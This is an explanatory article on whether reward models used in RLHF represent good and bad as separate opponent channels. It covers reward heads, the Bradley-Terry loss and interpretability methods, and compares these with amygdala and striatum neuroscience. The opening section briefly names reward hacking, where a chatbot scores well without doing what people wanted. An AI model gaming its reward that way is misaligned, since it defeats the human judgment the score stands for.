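# Do reward models encode approval and disapproval in separate opponent channels?

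## What a reward model is and four ways it could hold good and bad

A reward model is a neural network, trained on human preferences, that gives a written response a single numerical score. Developers use reward models to train chatbots. The chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the score stands in for human judgment, flaws in the score affect what the chatbot learns. The best-known example is reward hacking, in which the chatbot scores well without doing what people wanted.

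A reward model's score is higher for answers people like and lower for answers they dislike. The network may contain a single quantity that rises and falls the same way, or it may compute one signal for what is good about an answer and another for what is bad, then subtract the second from the first. Neuroscientists study a similar question in animal brains and have names and tests for the possibilities, but applying these to reward models first requires some technical setup.

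### From a language model to a score

A reward model usually starts out as an ordinary language model. A language model reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token, layer by layer, into a long list of numbers. These numbers are its activations. The last layer of the language model converts the final activations into a prediction of the next token. To make a reward model, developers take that layer off and put a reward head in its place, which produces a single number:

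r = w · h + b

Here h is the list of final activations at the last token of the response, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number called the bias. The dot product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. For example, if h were (2, −1, 0.5) and w were (1, 3, −2), w · h would be 2 − 3 − 1 = −2. In a small model such as Llama-3.2-1B, h has 2,048 entries. The head uses the last token because these models process text from left to right, so only the activations at the end reflect the whole response.

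In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) used this formula for a reward model that judges whether advice fits the customs of a given culture. They attached a head with random weights to each of two Qwen3 language models, then trained the head and the language model together. This changes both h and w, so how the reward model ends up representing good and bad could come from the original language model, the preference data, or both. *OR Else* (2026) instead froze the language model and trained only the head of its small reward model, so the head had to compute its score from information already in the activations.

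The training data are comparisons between responses. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected response. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the pairs are a noisy record of what people want.

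### The Bradley-Terry loss

To learn from pairs, a network needs a rule that connects two scores to one preference. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of contests from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the sigmoid formula by assuming that each response has a positive strength s and that A beats B with probability s_A / (s_A + s_B). Each strength is then written as s = e^r, where the score r can be any number. Dividing the top and bottom by e^(r_A) gives the sigmoid formula, 1 / (1 + e^(-(r_A - r_B))). Equal scores give A a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 3 gives about 95%.

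Training then adjusts the network to make the observed preferences probable. If A is the response people preferred, the loss for that pair (the quantity training tries to make small) is

loss = −log sigmoid(r_A − r_B)

The loss is about 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.31 when A leads by 1, 0.05 when A leads by 3, and 3.05 when A trails by 3. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

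Raising r_A slightly lowers the Bradley-Terry loss by exactly as much as lowering r_B by the same amount. Each comparison therefore pushes one score up and the other down equally, and the loss has no separate term for punishing bad answers. If the brain's reward and punishment systems learn from different events, nothing in this loss corresponds to that. Any separation between approval and disapproval inside the network must come from something other than the loss.

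### Why the score has no natural zero

Adding the same constant c to the scores of both responses to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, because the difference (r_A + c) − (r_B + c) is still r_A − r_B. Scores of 2 and −1 therefore fit the data exactly as well as 102 and 99, or −5 and −8.

Because both members of a pair answer the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) call two reward functions equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They prove that equivalent reward functions imply the same preferences and lead to the same best chatbot under the standard form of RLHF that penalises drift from the starting model. More data would not determine the constant either. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, with enough comparisons,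 the learned score converges to the true one only up to an additive constant.

The bias b in the reward head, for example, appears in both scores of a pair and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. The slope of the loss with respect to b is therefore exactly zero, so the preference data never change b.

Engineers who want a zero point in a reward model's scores have to set it themselves, and they set it in different places. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that answers written by their labelers averaged 0. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024) describes adding a loss term that pulls scores towards a mean of zero to keep training stable. Yuan and colleagues subtracted the median score on a validation set before using their model to train others. The same chatbot answer would be positive under the median rule and negative under the labeler rule if it scored above the median but below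 the average labeler-written answer.

So "disapproval" begins as relative, because a rejected response is only worse than the one it was paired with. In the culture data of Yuan and colleagues, an automatic judge graded responses from 1 to 5, and the researchers then paired higher-graded responses with lower-graded ones. A response graded 4 is rejected when paired with a 5 and preferred when paired with a 3.

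A trained reward model may still have an internal boundary between good and bad. The underlying language model was trained on an enormous amount of praise and complaint, and people who write "this is terrible" usually aren't comparing two things. A boundary learned from such text could survive preference training. The loss neither requires nor removes it, so experiments are needed to determine whether it exists.

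### Reward models that write their verdicts

Some current reward models have no reward head. *RRC* (2026) divides the mainstream designs into discriminative models, which map final activations to a number, and generative models, which write out a judgment as text. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) adds hybrids that do both, and calls scalar scores the most common format. Generative models are a serious alternative, but a more accurate judge does not always train a better model. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared judges that reason before choosing between two stories with judges that answer at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of pairs, but when the judges were used to train story-writing models, those that answered at once produced higher peak quality in seven of eight matched settings, as rated by a larger judge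 model.

Reward models that produce written verdicts have no w to inspect, and the question of how good and bad merge into one number applies most directly to models that output a single number. So from here on, "reward model" means the scalar kind unless otherwise stated.

### Tools for looking inside

Most research on the internals of these networks assumes that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, with the property increasing one way along it and decreasing the other. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists truthfulness, refusal and sentiment as properties for which researchers have found such directions in language models. Researchers measure a property by projecting the activations onto its direction, which means taking the dot product of the two. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026), for example, projected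 a language model's activations at layer 20 onto a trait's direction to measure how strongly the trait was present while the model played games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The reward head provides one direction, its weight vector w. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for inspecting reward models, adapts the standard tools to the head's single linear function. Projecting the final activations onto w gives the score, up to the bias. Every scalar reward model with a linear head therefore has a direction for approval and disapproval at its last step, so finding one there is expected. The important question is whether anything similar exists earlier, before the head adds everything together.

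Away from the head, researchers have to estimate directions. For pairs of contrasting texts, a common estimate is the difference-in-means vector, which is the average activation in one condition minus the average in the other (*The Assistant Axis*, 2026). A direction for politeness, for example, would be the average activation over polite replies minus the average over rude ones. Steering then tests whether the direction affects the model's output, by adding it to the activations while the model runs. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a language model's activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and added the result during generation, which shifted the text from negative to positive sentiment. Researchers often use the two techniques together. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) computed a difference-in-means vector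 for each behaviour, scaled it, and added it at layer 15 of the language model Llama 3.1 8B.

The output of a rectified unit, like the firing rate of a neuron, cannot go below zero. The standard version computes max(u, 0) from its input u, so 3 gives 3 and −3 gives 0.

Rectified units are the building blocks of the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a tool that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, write the common form in two lines:

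z = max(Wᵀx + b_e, 0)  
x̂ = Dz + b

The first line turns the activations x into a long list z of feature strengths, most of them zero. The second rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the activations by adding up the columns of D, each of which is one feature's direction, weighted by that feature's strength. Unlike a difference in means, this method needs no labels. The researcher looks afterwards at which texts activate each feature. One well-known language model feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

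### Four arrangements

Suppose a reward model scores four replies to a mathematics question. The first solves the problem, the second is an insult with no solution, the third solves the problem and insults the person who asked, and the fourth is just "Noted." The network could represent what is good and bad about these replies in at least four ways.

With a **signed axis**, the network holds one quantity, v, on one direction. It is positive for approval and negative for disapproval.

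With **independent channels**, the reward model holds a signal G for good and a signal D for bad, neither of which can go below zero. Both can be high at once, as for the rude but correct solution, or both low.

With **opponent channels**, the good and bad signals suppress each other before the network reads out their difference. A simple version is

g = max(G − kD, 0)  
d = max(D − kG, 0)  
score = g − d

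where k is the strength of the suppression. At k = 0 there is no suppression and the channels are independent. As k grows, strong evidence on one side increasingly silences the other.

With **no general code**, the network represents particular features such as correctness or rudeness, but not goodness or badness in general. The reward head gives these features positive or negative weights, so they raise or lower the reward.

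The table puts plausible numbers on the four replies, with k set to one half.

| Reply | Signed axis: v | Opponent: g, d | Independent: G, D | No general code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 3 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | correctness 3, insult 0 | 3 |
| Insult only | −3 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | correctness 0, insult 3 | −3 |
| Correct solution with insult | 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3, 3 | correctness 3, insult 3 | 0 |
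| "Noted." | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | correctness 0, insult 0 | 0 |

The last column is the same for all four arrangements. A linear head can produce these values by reading v directly, by giving two channels the weights 1 and −1, or by giving each particular feature its own weight. We therefore can't tell from the scalar scores alone which arrangement a network uses.

In the table, independent channels and no general code look nearly identical. Having the reward model score a different kind of text, such as a letter of condolence, would distinguish them. If the model has a general channel for good, a kind letter raises the same signal G that the correct solution raised. If it has no general code, the letter raises a different feature, kindness, and the model combines kindness and correctness only when the head adds them up.

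Any reward head's score equals the total of the terms that raise it minus the total size of the terms that lower it, so this split alone doesn't show that the model represents good and bad separately. The head in *OR Else* has a layer of 512 rectified units before its output, so its last step adds some non-negative numbers and subtracts others. It would do this even if the underlying language model had one signed axis for good and bad, or no general notion of good at all.

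### The rectified pair

There is one more way for a single axis to look like two channels. Take any signed quantity v and pass it through two rectified units, one of which sees it with the sign reversed:

p = max(v, 0)  
n = max(−v, 0)

If v is 2, then p is 2 and n is 0. If v is −2, then p is 0 and n is 2. It is always true that p − n = v and p + n = |v|. The difference gives the valence (how good or bad the thing is), and the sum gives the valence's strength regardless of sign, which is one ingredient of salience. The two units are never active together. Someone recording from them would find a "good" unit and a "bad" unit, but the pair holds exactly the same information as v. Opponent channels at full suppression, k = 1, reduce to the same pair with v = G − D. The two cases differ in whether G and D ever existed as separate signals upstream.

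This is a practical concern because an ordinary SAE has rectified features. Zhu and colleagues argue that it must therefore use two features, pointing in opposite directions, for a contrast that the network holds on one line, such as positive and negative sentiment. They modified an SAE to permit negative values and found a single feature that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, built another signed version and checked how often the two sides of a feature were opposites. In a blinded audit, opposites that anyone could name were rare. Both groups studied language models, not reward models. Given their results, any particular pair of features could still be a rectified pair, but that is a poor default explanation for all pairs.

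The pair also depends on where v = 0 falls, because the switch from n to p happens there and the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't determine which responses have that value. If we add 10 to v for every response and lower the bias to match, all the scores stay the same. But n is then zero for every response whose v was above −10, and p is positive for nearly all responses, including those that people disliked.

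## Good and bad in the amygdala and in human brain scans

Neuroscientists who find "good" cells and "bad" cells in a brain must also determine whether these carry two separate signals or two halves of one signal. Much of their evidence comes from the amygdala, a group of small nuclei deep in the brain. Researchers long associated it with fear because monkeys with amygdala damage are tame and seemingly fearless, but animals also need it for tasks in which they work for rewards.

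### Pictures that changed their meaning

A neuron that fires when a monkey sees a picture predicting a drink might be responding to the value of the drink or just to the shapes in the picture. In *The primate amygdala represents the positive and negative value of visual stimuli* (Paton, Belova and colleagues, 2006), Daniel Salzman's group at Columbia University trained two monkeys on abstract images. Some images came before a sip of liquid, some before a puff of air to the face, and some before nothing. The monkeys learned to lick before the liquid arrived and close their eyes before the puff. To separate the effect of value from that of shape, the experimenters then swapped the outcomes of the good and bad images without warning.

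If a cell responds to a picture's value rather than its appearance, its response to the picture should change after the swap. The responses of 100 of the 196 neurons changed. Sixty-one of these fired more when an image predicted liquid, and 39 fired more when the same image predicted air. On average, their responses changed at about the same trial as the monkeys' behaviour did. The two groups were not clearly clustered within the amygdala.

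A rectified pair would produce two kinds of cell, one for each half of a single axis. But *Complexity and Competition in Appetitive and Aversive Neural Circuits* (Barberini, Morrison and colleagues, 2012), a review from the same group, describes later experiments that fit this poorly. When pictures predicted a large reward, a small reward or an air puff, cells that preferred the air-puff picture also responded differently to the two reward pictures. The "bad" half of a rectified pair is zero for everything good, so its response would be the same for both rewards. The two kinds of cell look more like two copies of a whole signed axis, one with its sign reversed, with enough baseline firing for their activity to rise or fall.

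Salzman's group also compared how quickly cells learn in the amygdala and the orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal region involved in value-based choices. After a swap, positive cells finished changing many trials earlier in the orbitofrontal cortex than in the amygdala, while negative cells changed faster in the amygdala. If both kinds of cell in a region copied one value signal, they should update together, and the same region should be faster for both. So good and bad seem to be at least partly separate while the monkey is learning. The Bradley-Terry loss gives no comparable reason to expect a reward model to learn about good and bad at different speeds.

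### Two clusters that inhibit each other

Opponent channels also have to suppress each other, and the experiment with swapped pictures didn't test for that. Hagihara and Lüthi (2024), in *Bidirectional valence coding in amygdala intercalated clusters*, studied small groups of inhibitory neurons in the mouse amygdala called intercalated clusters. Their earlier work had shown that two of these clusters, the dorsomedial and the ventromedial, inhibit each other directly. In the new experiments, they recorded calcium signals, which rise when a neuron is active, through lenses implanted above the clusters while mice received foot shocks and, in later sessions, sweet drinks.

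A shock of the strength commonly used in fear experiments excited about 79% of the 127 neurons in the dorsomedial cluster. Stronger shocks produced larger responses, and a drink excited almost none of the neurons. In the ventromedial cluster, most of the 111 neurons were not excited by shocks, but 42% responded to sugar water or condensed milk when the mice were hungry. Those responses fell dramatically after the mice had eaten freely for a day. The drinks tasted the same, so the responses probably reflected how much the mouse valued them. Some cells responded more to one drink than the other, even though the experimenters had adjusted the milk so that mice liked the two about equally. Part of the signal was therefore specific to a particular reward rather than a measure of goodness in general.

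Hagihara and Lüthi propose the clusters as a neural basis for the opponent-process theory of motivation, which the psychologists Richard Solomon and John Corbit published in 1974. According to the theory, a good feeling follows when something bad ends or fails to arrive, and a bad feeling follows when something good does. The theory also describes how these reactions change with repeated exposure.

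Inhibition could link mutual suppression, which involves two signals at the same moment, to Solomon and Corbit's theory, which is about feelings that follow one another. During a shock, the dorsomedial cluster would suppress the ventromedial one. When the shock stopped, the ventromedial cells could rebound, perhaps as relief. About 4% of ventromedial neurons did respond at the end of a shock, and in the earlier work this cluster became more active when an expected shock didn't come. Hagihara and Lüthi leave for future work the opposite prediction, that dorsomedial cells should respond when an expected reward doesn't arrive.

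The mice never got a shock and a drink together. Opponent and independent channels respond identically to purely good and purely bad events, and differ only when good and bad are present together. The only evidence for opponent channels here is therefore the wiring, which is good evidence that suppression can happen but doesn't show how strong it is when a mouse gets a shock and a drink at once.

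### Food and shock in the same cells

In *Valence and salience encoding in the central amygdala*, Kong, Ancell and colleagues (2025) followed 303 neurons in mice through training with food pellets and foot shocks. They counted a cell as coding salience if food and shock changed its activity in the same direction, and as coding valence if it responded to only one of them or to the two in opposite directions. By these definitions, 65% of the cells coded valence and 15% coded salience. The rest didn't respond clearly to either food or shock.

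Of the 198 cells in the valence group, only 41 responded to food and shock in opposite directions, as expected from a signed axis. The other 157 responded to food alone or shock alone. The table gives the published counts, with brackets showing the number of cells expected if responses to food were unrelated to responses to shock (row total times column total, divided by 303).

| | Excited by shock | Inhibited by shock | No clear response to shock |
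|---|---|---|---|
| Excited by food | 36 (35) | 16 (14) | 60 (62) |
| Inhibited by food | 25 (27) | 10 (11) | 50 (47) |
| No clear response to food | 34 (33) | 13 (14) | 59 (59) |

The observed counts closely match the expected ones. A population built on one signed axis would have extra cells with opposite responses to good and bad, and a population that tracked salience would have extra cells that responded to both in the same direction. Neither excess appears, so the "salience cells" may be cells that happened to get both responses. Independent signals explain these counts best, though a balanced mixture of signed cells and salience cells could also produce them.

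Sorting cells by type may reveal a pattern that pooling them hides. *DRD1 and DRD2 dopamine-sensitive neurons in the central amygdala respond differently* sorted cells in one part of the central amygdala by which dopamine receptor they carry. Sucrose and cocaine strongly activated the D1 cells and suppressed the D2 cells, while bitter quinine mainly activated D2 cells, especially ones that sucrose had not activated. The same two receptors mark the go and no-go neurons of the striatum.

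Other neuroscientists give more weight to the overlap between the two populations. Fernando, Murray and Milton (2013), in *The amygdala*, accept that some neurons respond mainly to good things and others mainly to bad ones, but argue that "highly overlapping populations of neurons" encode the cues for both. They cite recordings from rats that learned one cue for fear, one for safety and one for reward. Some neurons responded to all three cues, and others responded to the fear and reward cues but not the safety cue. The populations also overlap considerably in the monkey data. Of the 61 cells that preferred pictures predicting liquid, 34 were excited by the air puff itself, more than the 23 excited by the liquid.

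Part of this difference in emphasis comes from how researchers sort cells. Paton and colleagues sorted them by preference, so a cell that fires for both pictures but more for the good one counts as positive. The overlap in the rat recordings comes from counting which cells respond at all. The same cells can therefore form distinct populations when sorted by preference and still overlap when sorted by response. A cell's full set of responses is more informative than either label about whether there is one axis or two.

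A cell that responds to food might also represent only food, not good outcomes in general. Kong and colleagues can't rule this out because they used only one good outcome and one bad one. In their commentary *Negative results positive for understanding the neural representation of valence*, Mohanta and Tye (2025) discuss new recordings from the ventral hippocampus, where cells encoded what a stimulus was rather than whether it was good or bad in general. This region seems to have no general code for valence, but Mohanta and Tye suggest that it supplies detail to other regions that do.

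### Three hypotheses and 397 scanning studies

Researchers can rarely record single neurons in people, so most human evidence comes from brain scans. *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect* (Lindquist, Satpute and colleagues, 2016) pooled 397 brain-scan studies, with 6,827 participants in total, to test three hypotheses.

The bipolar hypothesis, which corresponds to a signed axis, predicts regions whose activity rises or falls steadily from negative through neutral to positive. The bivalent hypothesis predicts one set of regions for positive feelings and another for negative ones, each unaffected by the other. It covers independent channels and some opponent ones, since Lindquist and colleagues allow the two systems to be negatively correlated. The third hypothesis is that the same regions, which the researchers call a valence-general "affective workspace", flexibly serve both kinds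 of feeling.

The researchers checked how often studies had reported activity near each voxel, a small block of brain tissue. They found no voxels that responded only to positive feelings and none that responded only to negative ones, though the bivalent hypothesis requires both kinds. One cluster, in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, fitted the bipolar hypothesis. Many regions, including the amygdala, the anterior insula and the ventral striatum, responded to both positive and negative feelings. At one point in the left amygdala, 22% of comparisons between positive and neutral conditions showed activity, as did 26% of comparisons between negative and neutral ones. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell from the whole pattern of activity whether a comparison involved positive or negative feelings. It was right 52% of the time, which is no better than chance.

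The test of the bipolar hypothesis was incomplete. Activity in a signed region should drop below its neutral level for one kind of feeling, but studies seldom report such drops and the database left them out. The shared activity could also reflect arousal, which is close to what salience means here, since most pictures and sounds that make people feel good or bad also arouse them.

A scanner would also show a valence-general result if cells that respond to good things were mixed with cells that respond to bad things, as they were in the monkeys. A voxel contains many thousands of neurons, and a scan measures changes in blood flow and oxygen across all of them. Suppose half the cells in a voxel together add 10 units of activity for good things and none for bad things, and the other half do the reverse. The voxel's total is then 10 for good things, 10 for bad things and 0 for neutral ones.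 This is the sum p + n = |v| again, and it makes the region look valence-general even though every cell is specialised. If each half also fell 10 units below its baseline for the kind of event it doesn't prefer, the total would always be zero and the region would seem uninvolved. The meta-analysis was coarser still, because it replaced each reported peak of activity with a 12-millimetre sphere.

The pooled scans are strong evidence against separate good and bad regions, but weak evidence about separate cells. Lindquist and colleagues acknowledge that finer-grained specialisation remains possible. But they suggest that one neuron can take part in a good feeling on one occasion and a bad one on another, which is a stronger claim than that good and bad cells are mixed together in the same regions. They cite a smell neuron in a much simpler animal, the worm *C. elegans*, that directs the worm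 towards or away from an odour depending on other chemicals in its nervous system.

Single studies can give more divided results. *Identifying the Representational Structure of Affect Using fMRI* compared a model based on valence and arousal with one based on separate positivity and negativity. The two models explained activity in similar numbers of voxels, but mostly in different places, and the effects of positivity and negativity didn't overlap.

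### Mixed feelings

People often say that they feel good and bad at once, for example at a bittersweet film. Opponent systems allow this if they only partly suppress each other, because both signals then stay active but weaker, as they did for the rude but correct solution. PsyPost's *Neuroscience is exploring how your brain lets you experience two opposite feelings* raises the objection that if the systems inhibit each other, it seems a person could only switch between the two feelings. That follows only if the suppression is complete.

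To detect mixed attitudes, psychologists ask people how positive something is, ignoring its negative side, and then how negative it is, ignoring its positive side. *Introducing the trier univalence neutrality ambivalence (TUNA) database* gives a common way to combine the two ratings, P and N:

ambivalence = (P + N)/2 − |P − N|

When positive and negative feelings are each rated from 0 to 6, two ratings of 6 give a score of 6, two ratings of 0 give a score of 0, and a 6 for positive with a 0 for negative gives −3. A single scale from bad to good would put the first two cases at its midpoint. High ratings on both scales don't prove that a person has both feelings at the same instant, because they may be thinking of different aspects in turn.

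In *Neural patterns associated with mixed valence feelings differ in consistency and predictability*, Vaccaro, Wu and colleagues scanned 27 people watching an animated film chosen to be bittersweet. Activity associated with mixed feelings was more consistent in some parts of the brain than in others, so a single answer for the whole brain is unlikely. In *Multiple scales of valence processing in the brain*, Man and Cunningham argue that a single dimension of valence and separate appetitive and aversive circuits can both be correct descriptions, at different levels. Large networks may respond to anything that matters, while smaller circuits within them specialise in good or bad and individual regions contain a mixture of cells. Someone watching the film could then have both signals active in different circuits and still make one overall judgment about whether to keep watching.

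## Go and no-go neurons in the striatum

The striatum, a large structure deep in the brain, helps animals choose actions, decide whether to continue them, and learn from rewards. Most of its neurons belong to one of two populations with opposite effects on action, so it is a natural place to look for opponent channels.

Neurons with the D1 dopamine receptor form the direct pathway. They inhibit output nuclei that normally suppress movement, which lets an action go ahead. Neurons with the D2 receptor form the indirect pathway, which takes a longer route and suppresses the action. Researchers often call the two groups "go" and "no-go" neurons.

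Dopamine excites D1 neurons and inhibits D2 neurons, so more dopamine immediately favours acting. It also affects what each population learns. Many dopamine neurons signal a reward prediction error, the reward an animal gets minus the reward it expected. When a reward is better than expected, dopamine rises, which strengthens recently active connections from the cortex to D1 neurons. When the reward is worse than expected, dopamine falls, which strengthens recently active connections from the cortex to D2 neurons. *Differential coding of reward and movement information* (Shin, Kim and Jung, 2018) found that in mice, activity in the direct pathway tended to rise with the value of a reward while activity in the indirect pathway fell. It suggested that the striatum represents value in the relative activity of the two pathways.

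That could still be a signed axis with a spare, reversed copy.

### A model with two weights

Mikhael and Bogacz (2016), in *Learning Reward Uncertainty in the Basal Ganglia*, proposed that the two populations together learn how variable a reward is as well as how large it is on average. Their model gives each action a go weight G, the strength of the connections from the cortex to its D1 neurons, and a no-go weight N, the same for its D2 neurons. The expected reward is G − N. After a reward r, the prediction error is δ = r − (G − N), and the weights change as follows:

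new G = G + α max(δ, 0) − βG  
new N = N + α max(−δ, 0) − βN

Here α is the learning rate and β is the rate at which both weights decay on each trial. Outcomes better than expected raise G, and outcomes worse than expected raise N.

Suppose α is 0.1 and β is 0.025. One cue always brings 4 units of reward, and another brings either 2 or 6 with equal probability. The table shows the values the weights settle around.

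| Reward | G | N | G − N | G + N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always 4 | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 or 6 | 5.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 | 8 |

In the last row, the expected reward is 3.2. If the reward is 6, the surprise of 2.8 adds 0.28 to G and decay removes 0.14, so G rises by 0.14. N falls by 0.06 from decay alone. If the reward is 2, the disappointment of 1.2 adds 0.12 to N and decay removes 0.06, so N rises by 0.06 while G falls by 0.14. The changes cancel over one large and one small reward. With the fixed reward there are no disappointments, so N stays at zero.

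The difference G − N is the same for both rewarded cues because both give an average reward of 4. Decay holds the difference at four fifths of that average, but this fraction is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect which action looks best. The sum G + N settles at α/β times the average size of the prediction error, and is much larger for the variable cue.

The sum is a rough measure of spread. It is 3.2 for a reward that never varies, and if β were as large as α, it would be 2 for both rewarded cues. Mikhael and Bogacz show that slower decay makes the sum more accurate but also makes the weights larger and learning slower.

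These rules use the same max functions as the rectified pair, but they split each error by sign before averaging, whereas the rectified pair splits a value only after good and bad have cancelled. Positive and negative errors therefore accumulate separately, and the two channels can carry information that is lost in a single signed value. A reward model could do something similar by adding up an answer's merits and faults separately.

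An animal could use the extra information to decide how much risk to take. In the model, an option's appeal is aG − bN, and dopamine raises a and lowers b. With a = 1.5 and b = 0.5, the fixed cue scores 4.8 and the variable one 7.2. Swapping a and b changes the scores to 1.6 and −0.8, so the animal prefers the safer, fixed cue. Mikhael and Bogacz compared the model with data from rats that chose between one certain pellet and a gamble on four pellets or none. The rats gambled more on drugs that activated either receptor and less on drugs that blocked either one. The model reproduced these choices fairly well, though with three parameters fitted to eight data points for each drug.

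The same rules can also separate an action's benefits from its costs. *Learning the payoffs and costs of actions* (Möller and Bogacz, 2019) describes a rat that must work to press a lever before it gets food. The effort produces a negative prediction error, which strengthens N, and the food then produces a positive one, which strengthens G. In a simulation that alternated a cost of 20 with a payoff of 20, both weights settled near 20. A single average would be zero, the same as for doing nothing. With separate weights, a hungry animal can emphasize the payoff without relearning. The rules can separate payoff from cost only if the two come at different times, because the model learns from one total at each moment.

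### Mice that learned more than the average

Distributional reinforcement learning methods in machine learning learn the whole distribution of possible rewards instead of just its average. To find out whether the brain does this too, Lowet, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning*, trained thirsty mice to associate odours with water. Two odours predicted no water, two predicted exactly 4 microlitres, and two predicted either 2 or 6 with equal probability, the same amounts as in the table above. Using two odours for each outcome let the researchers separate what an odour predicted from how it smelled. The mice licked about as much in anticipation of the variable reward as of the fixed one, so any difference in neural activity between the two is unlikely to have come from movement or preference.

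Lowet and colleagues recorded 13,997 striatal neurons in 12 mice with Neuropixels, thin probes that pick up many neurons at once. In the second before the water arrived, the main pattern of activity across the population separated rewarded odours from unrewarded ones and accounted for about 73% of the variation between odours. A second pattern, accounting for 10%, separated fixed from variable rewards. A classifier trained to tell one fixed odour from one variable odour also did better than chance on the other pair, so the activity partly reflected variability itself. This information was spread across the population. Fewer single neurons tracked variability than would be expected by chance from neurons responding to particular odours.

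Before training began, the researchers used a toxin to kill dopamine neurons supplying one side of the striatum in five mice. Activity on that side separated rewarded from unrewarded odours just as well, but fixed from variable rewards less well. This suggests that information about variability depends on dopamine more than the average does. It doesn't prove that the average can be learned without dopamine, because some dopamine neurons probably survived.

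Lowet and colleagues explain their results with a set of value predictors that learn at different rates from good and bad surprises. For the variable odour, a predictor that learns three times as fast from good surprises settles at 5, where the upward and downward updates balance: 3 × (6 − 5) = 1 × (5 − 2). One that learns three times as fast from bad surprises settles at 3. For the fixed odour, both settle at 4. In the model, D1 neurons encode the optimistic predictions and D2 neurons encode the pessimistic ones, with D2 activity falling as the predicted reward rises.

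The model therefore predicts that D1 neurons will represent the variable odour as further from "no water" than the fixed odour (5 versus 4), and that D2 neurons will represent it as nearer (3 versus 4). The researchers found this pattern when they imaged 945 D1 neurons in four mice and 1,106 D2 neurons in four others. D1 neurons mainly encoded the right tail of the reward distribution (the larger possible rewards), and D2 neurons mainly encoded the left tail (the smaller ones).

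The researchers also used light to excite or inhibit each cell type while mice waited for the water. Licking changed in the directions expected of go and no-go neurons, and the model predicted how the changes differed between odours. A close variant of the model fitted about as well.

These results fit the general idea behind G and N better than they fit the particular rules. In the table, N is 0 for no reward, 0 for the fixed reward and 2.4 for the variable one. If the activity of D2 neurons followed N, it would differ more between the variable odour and "no water" than between the fixed odour and "no water", but the imaging showed the reverse.

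The only unpleasant outcome for these mice was getting less water than they might have. Their D2 neurons carried a pessimistic estimate of reward, which is different from a general signal for bad. Other experiments make it hard to equate D1 with good and D2 with bad. *A distinct D1-MSN subpopulation down-regulates dopamine to promote negative emotional state* cites evidence that foot shocks activate both cell types, and that stimulating D1 neurons can make mice seek a place or avoid it, depending on the pattern of stimulation.

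### Learning with both pathways active

In the standard account of choice, the active neurons are the D1 neurons that promote the chosen action and the D2 neurons that suppress the alternatives. *Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) shows that this account conflicts with what is known about how D2 neurons learn.

Suppose a mouse can turn left or right. It turns right, with its "go right" and "don't go left" neurons active, and something bad happens. Dopamine falls, which strengthens the inputs to whichever D2 neurons were just active, in this case the "don't go left" neurons. Next time the mouse is less likely to go left, and so more likely to repeat its mistake. In simulations, a system with these rules learned a two-choice task when it got rewards for correct actions but failed when it only got punishments for wrong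 ones.

Lindsey and colleagues propose that once the mouse has turned right, a further signal activates both "go right" and "don't go right". The fall in dopamine then strengthens the correct no-go neurons. In a simple linear version of the model, with D1 and D2 standing for the activity of the two populations that control one action,

change in (D1 − D2) is proportional to δ × (D1 + D2).

The difference between go and no-go activity selects the action, and their sum controls how much the animal learns about it. Adding equal activity to both doesn't change the difference, so the learning signal doesn't affect the choice. Recordings from spontaneously behaving mice supported the prediction that go and no-go neurons for the same action are active together after the action.

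The G and N model avoids the problem by assuming that only the chosen action's weights change, and this proposal offers a mechanism for that. It also means that go and no-go neurons can be active together without the animal having mixed feelings about the action. A reward model doesn't need such a mechanism, because its training procedure directly calculates how each weight affects the loss.

The two populations may not contribute equally to learning either. Daw, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning dynamically regulates stimulus discrimination of ventral striatal D1 receptor expressing neurons*, recorded 95 D1 and 115 D2 neurons while mice learned in a single session that one odour led to sweetened milk and another to nothing. D1 neurons became more selective for the rewarded odour as the mice's licking became more selective. The average selectivity of D2 neurons didn't change significantly.

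D1 neurons changed mainly by responding less to the unrewarded odour, and their average response to the rewarded one changed little. The mice seem to have learned that an odour was worthless mainly by weakening the "go" signal, with little increase in the "no-go" signal. When the researchers activated D1 neurons during the unrewarded odour, trained mice licked more in response to it and less in response to the rewarded odour.

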